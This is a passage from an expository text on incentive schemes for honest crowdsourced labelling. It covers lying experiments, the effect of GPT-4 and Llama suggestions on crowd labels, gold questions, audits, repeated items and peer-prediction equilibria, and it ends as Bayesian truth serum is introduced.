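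This criticism matters most for claims about what makes people more honest, including the claim that oaths do. As late as 2019, Gerlach and colleagues described the evidence that ethical reminders reduce lying as apparently unambiguous. The basic finding that some people lie and many do not is much harder to dispute. The odds of a fair coin or die are known exactly, and in many experiments people have reported favorable results more often than those odds predict.

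### Labels suggested by AI

All of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. It is hard to estimate how many raters now submit a chatbot's label as their own, because a label has no writing style that might reveal its source, and workers who hide the habit may also deny it in a survey. But researchers can study how an AI model's suggestions affect subjective labels when workers receive them openly.

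Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers recruited through the platform Prolific. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. For each excerpt they chose the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes proposed by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The suggestions appeared either as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as options already highlighted.

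When workers could not see the themes that GPT-4 proposed, 40% of those themes were chosen by a majority. When workers could see them, the share was between 81% and 87%. Highlighting the themes in advance had the strongest effect on unanimity, raising the share chosen by all five workers from 8% to 38%.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the themes the crowd chose and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the score rose because the crowd's labels had moved towards them. When the experiment was repeated with suggestions from Meta's Llama, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

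These workers should not be called liars, because the requester gave them the suggestions and they broke no rule by accepting them. They rated the suggestions as somewhat to very helpful, finished no faster than the workers without suggestions, and were not significantly more likely to fail simple comprehension questions. If a worker reads a passage, sees "mistrust" beside it and comes to agree, the suggestion has changed the worker's signal, and the label reports that new signal truthfully. Some workers may have accepted suggestions without thinking, and their labels would look the same.

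Either way, the effect on the requester's data can be large. Without suggestions, the theme "basing decisions on data" was the rarest reason people gave for their vaccine decisions, appearing in 4 of the 200 excerpts. With text suggestions from GPT-4, it appeared in 19. A researcher studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated could reach different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Llama and GPT-4 also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's and found an F1 of 0.62. If that pattern is common, workers who secretly use different chatbots could still agree with each other more often than honest workers do. Both models are old, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

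### Evidence from opinions

Schroeder's experiment also gives some idea of how carefully people do subjective work. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, or roughly 100 words, and workers without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each. That is enough time to read an excerpt and quickly answer seven questions about it, although a minority of workers may have read nothing.

Workers failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions, which is about the rate that ordinary disagreement would produce without any carelessness. The questions were subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues had chosen them because 13 or 14 out of 15 earlier workers gave the same answer. On each question, then, 7% to 13% of the earlier workers had disagreed with the majority.

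In their flu-vaccine study, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues tested whether people who had lied to qualify would also misstate their opinions, perhaps by guessing what a truly eligible person would say. They asked everyone who qualified how much they agreed with three statements about childhood vaccines, and turned the answers into a score from 1 (most hesitant) to 5 (least hesitant). In the control group, people who reported getting a flu vaccine averaged 3.87 and those who did not averaged 3.58.

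From the figures above, about 17% of the people who claimed a vaccine to qualify were lying. This group's average should have been about 3.82 if the liars gave the opinions typical of unvaccinated people, or 3.87 if they imitated vaccinated people. The actual average was 3.81, which fits honest opinions slightly better, but its margin of error covers both values.

About 13% of the people who qualified by saying they had not been vaccinated were lying. The group's average score, where lower means more hesitant, would have been 3.62 if the liars had given their honest opinions and 3.58 if they had imitated unvaccinated people. The actual average was 3.43. Some liars may have exaggerated their hesitancy to make their story convincing, but to explain the whole gap they would have had to average about 2.4, far more hesitant than people who really were unvaccinated, so much of the gap is probably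 chance. The study does not show whether people who lie about a fact to get into a task also lie about their opinions during it.

### From coin flips to offensive comments

People who report coin flips on Mechanical Turk and people who rate offensive comments both work alone for small sums, without having to fear that anyone will prove them wrong. This last point may be important. Gerlach and colleagues compared die-roll and matrix experiments and found that the share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower when the experimenter could trace each person's true result. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that people lie less when they might be caught.

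Gerlach and colleagues also found that people avoid claiming large rewards when the claim would be hard to believe. That restraint is weak in labelling because "fine" is a believable answer to almost any comment, whereas ten heads in a row looks suspicious. The format of the label may matter too. Someone reporting a single coin toss can only tell the truth or claim the opposite, while someone who rolls a three can call it a four. Fewer people lied about coins than about dice, so raters might be more willing to shift their answers slightly on a five-point scale of offensiveness than to reverse a yes-or-no answer, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested on labels.

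The rate of lying for money is the figure least likely to carry over to labeling. Workers earned 10 cents for each head they falsely reported, whereas under flat pay every label earns the same. An agreement bonus does make one answer pay more, but the temptation to lie is small. In the running example, with a 5-cent bonus for matching one honest peer, a lie is worth a penny to an offended rater. Lying was no more common at $20 than at $5 in the flu-vaccine study, but that is weak evidence of what people will do for a penny, hundreds of times a day.

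Shirking probably carries over better to labelling, though it is hard to say whether the rate would be higher or lower. Reading a comment has more purpose than flipping a coin, which should encourage people to do it. But the coin-flippers had to make an effort only once, while a labelling job may require it hundreds of times, for a few cents each time.

Even a requester who knew the exact rate of shirking could not work out how the labels had changed without knowing what the shirkers clicked. Suppose 40% of raters in the running example do not read the comments. If they all click "fine", the share of "offensive" labels on contested comments falls from 40% to 24%, while agreement between two raters rises from 76% to 82%. If they choose at random instead, the share of "offensive" labels rises to 44% on contested comments and to 20% on plain comments, which offend nobody, and agreement falls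 to 59%.

Coin experiments can measure lying because the pattern of honest reports is known, but no such benchmark exists for offence. The design of the flu-vaccine study partly gets around this. A requester could randomly assign raters to flat pay or a bonus for matching other raters, and give both groups the same comments. Suppose 20% of labels are "offensive" under flat pay and 15% are under the bonus. If the bonus only changes labels from "offensive" to "fine", it has changed a quarter of the labels that would have been "offensive" under flat pay. The requester can learn this without knowing what any individual rater felt. However, the comparison measures only the misreporting that the bonus adds. It doesn't detect raters who would click "fine" without reading under either payment scheme, because they are in both groups.

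## Checking workers with known answers, audits and repeated items

To find workers who click without reading, requesters usually check their labels on gold questions, which are tasks whose accepted answers the requesters already know. They mix a few into each batch at random, so that workers can't tell which tasks these are, and pay a bonus for getting them right. Goel and Faltings (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Trust* that because this bonus doesn't depend on anyone else's labels, gold questions can make careful work the best choice whatever the other workers do.

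### How large the bonus must be

Suppose a worker passes the check with probability p₁ after reading the batch and p₀ without reading it. Reading costs the worker c in time and effort, and passing earns a bonus B. Reading raises the expected bonus from B × p₀ to B × p₁, so it is worthwhile only if

B × (p₁ − p₀) > c

In a hypothetical batch of 100 comments, a worker can read each comment in 15 seconds or click through it in two. Reading the batch takes about 22 minutes longer, which is worth $4.33 at $12 an hour. The batch includes four gold comments, each so harmless or so vile that an honest rater gives the accepted label 95% of the time. An honest rater has an 81% chance of getting all four right, and a worker who flips a coin has a 6% chance, so a bonus for getting all four right must be more than $5.76 to make up for the extra time.

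Adding gold questions helps only if the requester allows an occasional mistake. If workers must answer all ten correctly, an honest rater passes 60% of the time and the bonus has to rise to $7.25. If the requester allows one mistake, the honest rater passes 91% of the time, the coin flipper passes 1% of the time, and a $4.80 bonus is enough. The gold comments must also include several that are plainly offensive, or a worker who always clicks "fine" will pass.

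### Gold questions about contested comments

Suppose the bonus depends on a single contested comment from the running example, which the requester considers fine. An honest rater passes 60% of the time and a coin flipper 50%, so the bonus would have to exceed $43 for reading to pay better than flipping a coin. A worker who always clicks "fine" passes every time, so no bonus can make reading pay better than that. If the requester considers the comment offensive, honest raters pass only 40% of the time and do worse than the coin flipper.

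A bonus of this kind is a form of output agreement in which the requester is the only peer. Workers learn a little more about the requester's opinion each time they lose a bonus. That is useful when they are supposed to apply a written rule, but when they are asked whether a comment offends them, it trains them to report the requester's opinion instead of their own.

A requester can avoid this by using only blatant comments as gold. Workers then have no reason to lie about contested comments, but they also have little reason to think about them, because someone who skims for slurs and clicks "fine" on everything else will pass.

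### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt the method to comparisons of AI responses. They argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. To find such questions, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer the first response in each pair, and they keep the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. In the tenth of pairs furthest from 50%, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested.

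Liu and colleagues' contract pays a base amount plus a bonus to workers whose answers to the gold questions suggest enough care. As the number of gold questions grows, a careful worker becomes almost certain to pass and can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark. They prove that, because of this, extra questions reduce the role of luck in the bonus much more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistics. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

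They also ran a test with 90 workers on Prolific. Each worker saw nine pairs of AI responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 workers, the gold pairs looked like the others. For the other 45, the same two pairs came with a sentence announcing an attention check and naming the response to select. The table shows how accurately workers answered the remaining seven pairs.

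| Gold questions | Workers who passed | Workers who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced as attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good workers from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But that four-point difference is less than a third of one answer per worker on seven questions, and it could easily be chance in groups this small. Every worker had gold questions, so the test can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It also provides no evidence about divisive comparisons, because the seven other pairs had clear answers too. Since a model picked the gold questions, a worker who pasted everything into a chatbot would probably have passed.

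### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) use gold questions to get workers to admit when they are unsure, which they do by clicking an "I'm not sure" button. In their example, there are three gold questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct gold answer doubles the reward, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability p of being right, answering multiplies the expected reward by 2p, so it raises the expected reward only if p is above 50%. To set a different confidence threshold T, the requester multiplies the reward by 1/T instead of 2 for each correct gold answer.

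The rule is harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that it is the only one that gives workers the right incentive to skip and pays nothing to a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. At confidence T, a worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any question

pay if skipped = T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong

Suppose a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If the worker instead answers one of the skipped questions, the expected pay must still be zero. Pay can't be negative, so it must be zero whether the new answer is right or wrong. Repeating the argument for the remaining questions shows that one mistake must always cancel the whole reward.

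This keeps payments to spammers low. Someone who guesses on three yes-or-no gold questions earns an average of 10 cents out of a possible 80, compared with 40 cents if the requester rewarded each question separately. A worker who skips everything also gets 10 cents. The requester has to pay this because workers who know none of the answers would otherwise have to guess to earn anything.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on nine Mechanical Turk tasks involving images, text and speech, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted than workers paid a fixed sum per correct answer, usually at the same cost or less. Majority labels also improved in most comparisons, and the error rate often fell by half or more. But Shah and Zhou introduced the skip button and the payment rule together, so we can't tell from the experiment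 how much the payment rule contributed.

All of those questions had correct answers. On a contested comment, a worker can only estimate the chance that the requester agrees. Suppose the requester's opinion is like that of a random reader, and an offended rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the accepted answer is "fine", while a rater who saw nothing wrong thinks the chance is 85%. With a threshold of 50%, both should answer "fine". With a threshold of 75%, the offended rater should skip and the other should still answer "fine". Nobody would report "offensive" in either case, although with the 75% threshold the requester could in principle work out from the skips who was offended.

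### Spot checks and audits

Putting gold questions in every batch is expensive because the requester pays for labels it already has. Goel and Faltings add that gold questions leak easily when the requester reuses them for all workers. A requester can instead check only some workers and pay the rest a fixed sum. If the chance of a check is q, the condition for reading becomes q × B × (p₁ − p₀) > c. Checking one worker in ten would raise the $5.76 bonus to about $58. Goel and Faltings compare this to fines on public transport, which must be higher when inspections are rare.

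Spot checks are still a useful benchmark. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates other payment schemes by the share of tasks that would need spot-checking to motivate workers equally well. A scheme scores 1 if it matches checking every task, and 0 if it does no better than paying at random. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) concludes that when workers could all follow the same easy cue, spot checks can need less ground truth on their own than when combined with peer prediction.

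Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, calculate how many audits are needed to keep people honest when they report their own scores, as in a home exam that students mark themselves. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anyone can take a grade of γ without being audited. The examiner audits a higher claim t with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ), and a person caught lying gets −ξ. A liar's expected grade is then γ, which was available without lying. If γ is 0.5 and liars who are caught get zero, the examiner must audit 37.5% of those who claim 0.8. If they get −1 instead, auditing 17% is enough. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting their conditions improves on this trade-off between auditing people and overgrading them.

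This kind of audit only works when there is a true score to discover, so it can't be used on reports of offence. A requester could still use one to check that workers belong to the group they claim, or that a comment was on the screen long enough to read.

### Spreading trust from a few checked workers

Goel and Faltings propose a scheme that needs gold tasks for only a handful of workers. These first workers label some gold tasks and some new ones. The requester estimates their accuracy from the gold tasks, then uses their labels on the new tasks to check a second group of workers. The second group's labels are used to check a third group, and so on.

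The workers used as checks don't have to be very accurate, provided the requester knows how accurate they are. Suppose one of them is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no tasks, and a new worker agrees with them 74% of the time. If the new worker's accuracy is a, and the two make mistakes independently, the agreement rate should be 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.74 gives an accuracy of 80% for the new worker.

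Each worker's pay is a constant β multiplied by

accuracy when the answer is yes + accuracy when the answer is no − 1

Someone who always clicks the same label scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a coin flipper also averages zero. A worker who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of task scores 0.6, so reading the tasks is worthwhile if 0.6β outweighs the effort. This holds however the other workers behave, as long as each worker treats all the tasks in a batch alike. Goel and Faltings also consider the scheme fair, because a worker's expected pay doesn't depend on the skill of the person used to check them.

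In their simulations, 30 gold tasks given to five workers were enough to start a chain that then covered groups of 25, 125 and 625 workers. Honest workers earned more on average than those who ignored the tasks or reversed their answers. In a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, workers paid this way spent longer on hard language questions and answered them more accurately.

The scheme assumes that every task has a correct answer, but in the running example the requester could treat whether a comment is contested as the hidden fact, and count "offensive" as a yes. This would require some gold comments already known to be plain or contested, perhaps from earlier ratings. An honest rater labels every plain comment "fine" and 40% of contested ones "offensive", for a score of 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. Always clicking "fine" scores zero, so honest rating earns more, even though the requester never decides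 whether a comment is offensive.

The formula's weakness is that it treats being hard to offend as a lack of skill. A rater who takes offence at 60% of contested comments earns six times as much as one who takes offence at 10%. Raters who can recognise a contested comment without being offended by it would also earn the most by calling it offensive.

### Showing the same item twice

A requester can repeat items and compare each worker's answers with their own earlier ones, rather than with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why agreement with an expert reveals little about a worker's care when the task is to state a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, and a careful worker and an expert each choose like a random member of the public. They agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a worker who flips a coin agrees with the expert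 50% of the time.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to review to tell fully careful workers from less careful ones. For three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 labels per worker. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, reviewing that many would be little different from having the expert do much of the labelling. The test would need far fewer labels for the fourth dataset, in which most preferences are clear.

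Their alternative is to show a worker some comparisons twice and count the contradictions. Let η be the share of comparisons that the worker judges carefully, and suppose they flip a coin on the rest. If δ/2 is the chance that a careful judgement changes between the two showings, the two labels match with probability

η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Checking whether workers repeat their own answers doesn't depend on how divided the public is. If careful judgements never change, a fully careful worker always gives the same answer to a repeated item, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so on 90% of repeats. Over thirty repeats, the less careful worker would contradict themselves at least once 96% of the time. In simulations, repeats identified careless workers with fewer errors than expert review could achieve even in theory, over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage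 was largest on the dataset with the most close comparisons.

Repeats also appear to make incentives cheaper. Suppose the requester pays in proportion to the share of labels that match, and workers care only about their average earnings. With repeats and δ at 0.1, the payment rate must be about 2.2 times the cost of extra care, compared with 50 times for expert review of 60–40 comparisons.

These results depend on the assumption that careless workers answer at random. A worker who always picks the response on the left is consistent without reading either response. The requester can catch this worker by swapping the two responses the second time they are shown, but swapping doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer response. It also doesn't help when workers label comments as offensive or fine, because a worker who always clicks "fine" never contradicts themselves.

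Honest raters, however, sometimes change their minds. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches on 95% of repeats and a worker with a fixed rule on 100%. In the condition for a worthwhile bonus, p₁ − p₀ is then negative, so a larger bonus makes the fixed rule more attractive. Repeats can detect random clicking, but tying pay to them gives workers who click at random a reason to switch to a fixed rule. Blatant gold comments would catch a worker who always clicks "fine", so using both checks works better than using repeats alone.

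### Comparing a better model with a worse one

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, who sometimes see two responses to their own question and pick one. The company can't easily plant gold questions or repeats among questions that users write themselves. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) would pick the stronger model's response about 37 times in 50, and a user who clicks at random (η = 0) about 25 times.

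Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining choices. Across four settings, the model's win rate against the untrained version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when they trained on everyone's choices. Filtering didn't help when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users alike picked each response half the time.

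In the simulation, all attentive users had the same taste. A real user might read carefully and still prefer the weaker model's answers as often as the stronger model's, perhaps because they are shorter. That user's record would look like a coin flipper's, and the company would discard it. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account, which would help more if users differ in what they ask than if they differ in what they like. They also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges, but this would give users a reason to guess which response came from the stronger model and choose it.

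## Paying a label for how well it predicts another worker's label

Gold questions don't work for contested comments, because the requester has no accepted answer to compare labels with. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues instead compares each label with another worker's. Output agreement also does this, but it simply pays for a match, while peer prediction treats the label as a forecast of the other worker's label and pays according to how good the forecast is.

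### From a label to a forecast

The worker reads a comment and reports "offensive" or "fine", as in any labelling job. The requester then picks another worker who labelled the same comment (the peer) and uses the common prior and the first worker's report to calculate how likely an honest peer is to give each label. In the running example, a report of "offensive" produces a forecast of 40% "offensive" and 60% "fine", and a report of "fine" produces a forecast of 15% "offensive" and 85% "fine".

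Finally, the requester scores the forecast against the peer's actual label with a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who reports "offensive" earns 2 × 0.40 − (0.40² + 0.60²) = 0.28 if the peer also says "offensive". The requester calculates the other scores the same way.

| | Peer says "offensive" | Peer says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "offensive" | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Rater reports "fine" | −0.445 | 0.955 |

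An offended rater who expects honest peers thinks there is a 40% chance of landing in the left column. Reporting "offensive" therefore earns 0.40 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.52 on average, and reporting "fine" earns 0.395. A rater who saw nothing wrong puts the chance of the left column at 15%, and expects 0.745 from reporting "fine" and 0.62 from "offensive". Each of them loses 0.125 on average by lying, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. The raters don't have to do this arithmetic. Miller and colleagues ask only that they trust the requester to do it correctly and expect the other raters to be honest.

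A rater who reports "offensive" earns more when the peer disagrees, but they can't choose the peer's label, so only the differences within each column affect what they should report. Matching the peer earns 0.725 more than not matching when the peer says "offensive", and 0.275 more when the peer says "fine". The method therefore creates the same incentives as an agreement bonus of those amounts. Ordinary output agreement pays the same for both matches, which is why it pushes an offended rater towards the more common label. With the unequal bonus, reporting "offensive" pays better for anyone who expects more than 27.5% of peers to do so, a threshold halfway between the 15% and the 40%.

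### Paying enough to make reading worthwhile

If the others are honest, a worker who clicks "fine" on everything averages 0.675 points a comment and an honest rater averages 0.70, so reading earns only 0.025 points more. The requester therefore has to multiply all the scores by a constant large enough that this difference compensates for the effort of reading.

In the running example, the constant has to be large. Reading a comment instead of clicking through it takes about 13 seconds, or 4.3 cents at $12 an hour, so a point must be worth at least $1.73. If the requester can't charge workers for bad scores and uses the equivalent agreement bonus, an honest rater earns 42 cents a comment on average. The cheapest rule of this kind, which pays four times as much for a match on "offensive" as for a match on "fine", costs about 22 cents a comment. Four gold questions in a batch of 100 comments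 gave the same incentive for about 5 cents a comment, but only to read closely enough to spot the blatant cases. Peer prediction costs more because a single peer's label is weak evidence that a worker read the comment.

The scores also depend a good deal on luck, which matters to workers who dislike risk. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several peers and paying the average score. They also suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning.

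### When everyone says "fine"

If all raters say "fine" without reading, each earns 0.955 on every comment, while honest raters average 0.70. No rater gains by deviating alone, because a rater who reports "offensive" when the peer says "fine" gets 0.68. Everyone saying "offensive" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 0.28.

The incentive to be honest can also disappear while some workers are still honest. To maximize their pay, an offended rater should report "offensive" only if they expect at least 27.5% of peers to do the same on a contested comment. Since 40% of peers are offended by such a comment, about 69% of those offended must report it. If 40% of workers click "fine" without reading and the rest answer honestly, the share of "offensive" labels on contested comments drops to 24%, and an offended rater who knows this earns more by saying "fine".

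*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium of the method for two labels and shows that there are always between seven and nine. By its classification, the running example has seven. In some of these equilibria, raters partly randomize. In one such equilibrium, offended raters say so 69% of the time and everyone earns 0.76 on average, again more than honesty pays.

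Workers can gain a lot by lying together even when the gain from honesty is tiny. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a restaurant satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every rate in that range equally likely. A satisfied customer expects to earn 0.530 by saying so and 0.524 by lying. If all customers report that they were satisfied, each earns about 0.715.

### Why these equilibria can't be removed

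Waggoner and Chen showed that uninformative equilibria are practically unavoidable when a requester compares reports only with each other. If the other workers all ignore the comments, a worker who reads them learns nothing about the reports that determine their own pay, and so can ignore the comments too without earning less.

That result leaves open how much the uninformative equilibria pay. Jurca and Faltings (2005) showed in *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* that in the simplest case, with two workers, one task and two labels, every scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

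For honesty to be an equilibrium, a match must pay more than a mismatch, whichever label the peer gives. (If one label paid better regardless of the peer's, everyone would report it.) So if honest raters received the payment for matching their peer's label each time they mismatched, their average earnings would rise, in the running example from 0.70 to 0.82. This higher figure is an average of the two matching payments, 0.28 and 0.955, so it can't exceed the larger one. Raters can all collect the larger payment every time by always giving the label that earns it, which pays them more than honesty does.

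Rewriting the payments only changes which label pays the most when everyone agrees on it. With the equivalent bonus of 0.725 and 0.275, honest raters earn 0.245 on average, and raters earn the most if they all say "offensive".

### Relying on honesty as the obvious choice

Workers who never meet still have to settle on one equilibrium among several. According to *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, Miller and colleagues argue that honesty is the natural focal point (the choice people expect one another to make without discussing it), because raters can't easily communicate and many would rather tell the truth. Waggoner and Chen mention a similar argument, that people who are asked a question will simply answer it. Gao and colleagues, who later tested a peer-prediction scheme on Mechanical Turk workers, see little theoretical or empirical support for the claim that honesty is the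 focal point.

The argument is weakest for workers who look at the payment table. The largest payment in it is 0.955, and "everyone says fine" is as easy to think of as "everyone tells the truth". Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, note that workers wouldn't need to talk to each other, because a public blog announcing the most profitable strategy would be enough.

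Miller and colleagues offer some protection against collusion. The requester can choose peers at random after all the labels are in, which makes it harder for two friends to help each other. The requester can also look for suspicious patterns and bring in an outside expert, or subtract another rater's score from each rater's own so that the payments always sum to zero. Workers who all say "fine" then earn the same as workers who are all honest, but they still save the effort of reading.

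Another remedy is to compare some labels with reports that the requester trusts. Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, start from an example in which always giving positive feedback pays 0.95 and honesty pays 0.79, and ask how often the peer's report must be a trusted one to remove the bad equilibria. For subjective labels, a trusted report can be any honest report from someone who read the comment, such as a member of the requester's staff, and need not be a correct answer. In the running example, however, more than 69% of the comparisons would have to use trusted reports before an offended rater would say so in a crowd that always says "fine", which is so many that the staff might as well label the comments themselves.

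### Comparing a label with several others

The proof that some uninformative equilibrium pays more than honesty applies to schemes that compare each report with a single peer's. In their 2009 paper, Jurca and Faltings avoid this result by comparing each report with at least three others, paying the most when all but one of them agree with it and little or nothing when they all do.

They illustrate this with customers rating a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. With one peer, a suitable rule pays $2.62 for a match on "bad work" and $1.54 for a match on "good work", which makes every lie cost $1. With three peers, they propose these payments:

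| | No peer reports good work | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports bad work | 0 | $12.37 | 0 | a tiny sum |
| Customer reports good work | a tiny sum | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

If everyone always reports good work, or everyone always reports bad work, each customer gets nothing and could earn the tiny sum by switching, so neither is an equilibrium any longer. Lying still costs an honest customer at least $1 on average, because seeing good work makes "two of three" more likely relative to "one of three".

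With this protection, the requester pays honest customers about $1.82 on average. The requester can reduce that to $1.30 by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which unanimous reports are still an equilibrium but pay slightly less than honesty.

Both versions assume that colluding workers all follow the same plan. Gao and colleagues point out that a group of four can have another kind of equilibrium, in which three always give one label and the fourth always gives the other. Under the payments in the table, three customers who always report bad work would earn $12.37 each while the fourth got almost nothing. Strangers would struggle to divide up these roles, but one person with four accounts could assign them easily. Jurca and Faltings accept that no payment rule can stop a group that includes every worker and can share its earnings, since the group will pick whichever reports pay the most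 in total. They consider only strategies without randomization.

The three-peer rule does not work for the running example. Jurca and Faltings start from the observation that even the best products are occasionally defective, but in the example plain comments never offend anyone. A single honest "offensive" label therefore proves that a comment is contested, and a second one adds nothing. When a rater is offended, the probabilities that one of three peers and that two of three peers are offended rise by the same factor, so no payments can separate the two kinds of rater in the way the rule requires.

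If plain comments offended 10% of raters, the rule would work, but it would be expensive. To make a lie cost the rater just 1 cent, the requester would have to pay about 31 cents for "offensive" and 16 cents for "fine" when exactly two of three peers agree with the label. Honest raters would average 5.6 cents a comment, compared with 3.75 cents under the cheapest one-peer rule.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

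Kong and colleagues leave the other equilibria in place but make them all pay less than honesty. They choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on the item. To make the uninformative equilibria pay less too, they fine a worker whenever all the other workers give the same label. A worker's report can't affect their own fine, so the fine lowers pay in a crowd that always agrees without changing which report is best. Unlike Jurca and Faltings's analysis, their proof also covers workers who randomize or follow different strategies from one another.

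Their design needs two labels that aren't equally common overall, and the impressions of every pair of raters must be related in the same way. Having an impression must also make a rater think others are more likely to share it. Most importantly, there must be enough raters that honest ones rarely all agree, since otherwise the fine falls on honest people. The design is impossible with only two raters, but Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough when the share who would give one of the labels is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%.

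Adding raters doesn't help in the running example, because honest raters all say "fine" on every plain comment and so pay the penalty at least half the time. Suppose the requester keeps the quadratic rule, collects eleven labels per comment and sets the penalty at 0.52, just enough to make honesty pay better than everyone always saying "fine". Honest raters then average 0.44, but they could average 0.50 in another equilibrium, where raters label as "offensive" about 15% of the comments they see nothing wrong with. These false labels usually break the unanimity, so nobody pays the penalty. Moderation data often contain many items that nobody objects to, so this is a serious limitation for labels of offence.

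### Knowing the prior

In all of these schemes, the requester must know how often raters form each impression and how strongly one rater's impression predicts another's. Miller and colleagues would estimate both from past ratings. The requester groups old items by the share of raters who gave each label and counts the items in each group. In the running example, well-labelled old comments would form one cluster at 0% "offensive" and another around 40%.

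But past ratings record what workers reported, which may differ from the signals they received. If an earlier agreement bonus taught everyone to say "fine", the records will contain no contested comments, and the requester will have no basis for forecasting another worker's label differently after an "offensive" label than after a "fine" one.

In the running example, small errors in the requester's estimates don't give anyone a reason to lie, because the dividing line only has to fall between 15% and 40%. If the requester knows that half the comments are contested, it can estimate the share of raters those comments offend at anywhere from about 21% to 63% without anyone gaining by lying. The margin is much smaller in the restaurant example, where a dissatisfied customer expects 57% of others to be satisfied and a satisfied one expects 62%.

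Raters may also know something the requester doesn't. A rater who can tell that a comment will upset more people than the prior implies may earn more by misreporting their own label to improve the forecast of another worker's label. Miller and colleagues would let raters state such beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item.

Even an accurate prior may be too coarse, because offence comes in degrees. A rater who finds a comment only just offensive might expect 25% of peers to call it offensive, which is below the 27.5% line, and would earn more by saying "fine". Miller and colleagues show that if there are only two kinds of item, and impressions relate to the kind of item in a certain way, the requester can choose cut-offs between labels that keep honest reporting an equilibrium. They leave more complex cases open. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*,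 Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) examine several well-known schemes that are truthful when impressions are yes or no. They find that the guarantee generally fails when raters turn a graded impression into one of two labels, because raters near the threshold can gain by misreporting.

A requester who moves to a new forum, or whose old forum takes up a new subject, may have no relevant history from which to estimate a prior. Later schemes try to get the missing information from the workers, either by asking for their predictions or by using their labels on many other items. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note that the ESP game seems not to need a known prior.

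## Asking workers to predict what others will say

The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues works only if the requester knows how often raters form each impression. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), published in 2004, gets this information from the workers. Each worker gives a label and also predicts what share of all workers will give each label. BTS rewards workers for accurate predictions and for giving labels that turn out to be more common than the workers predicted.

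### The score

A worker who gives the label k receives

score = ln( a(k) / g(k) ) + α Σ a(j) ln( y(j) / a(j) )

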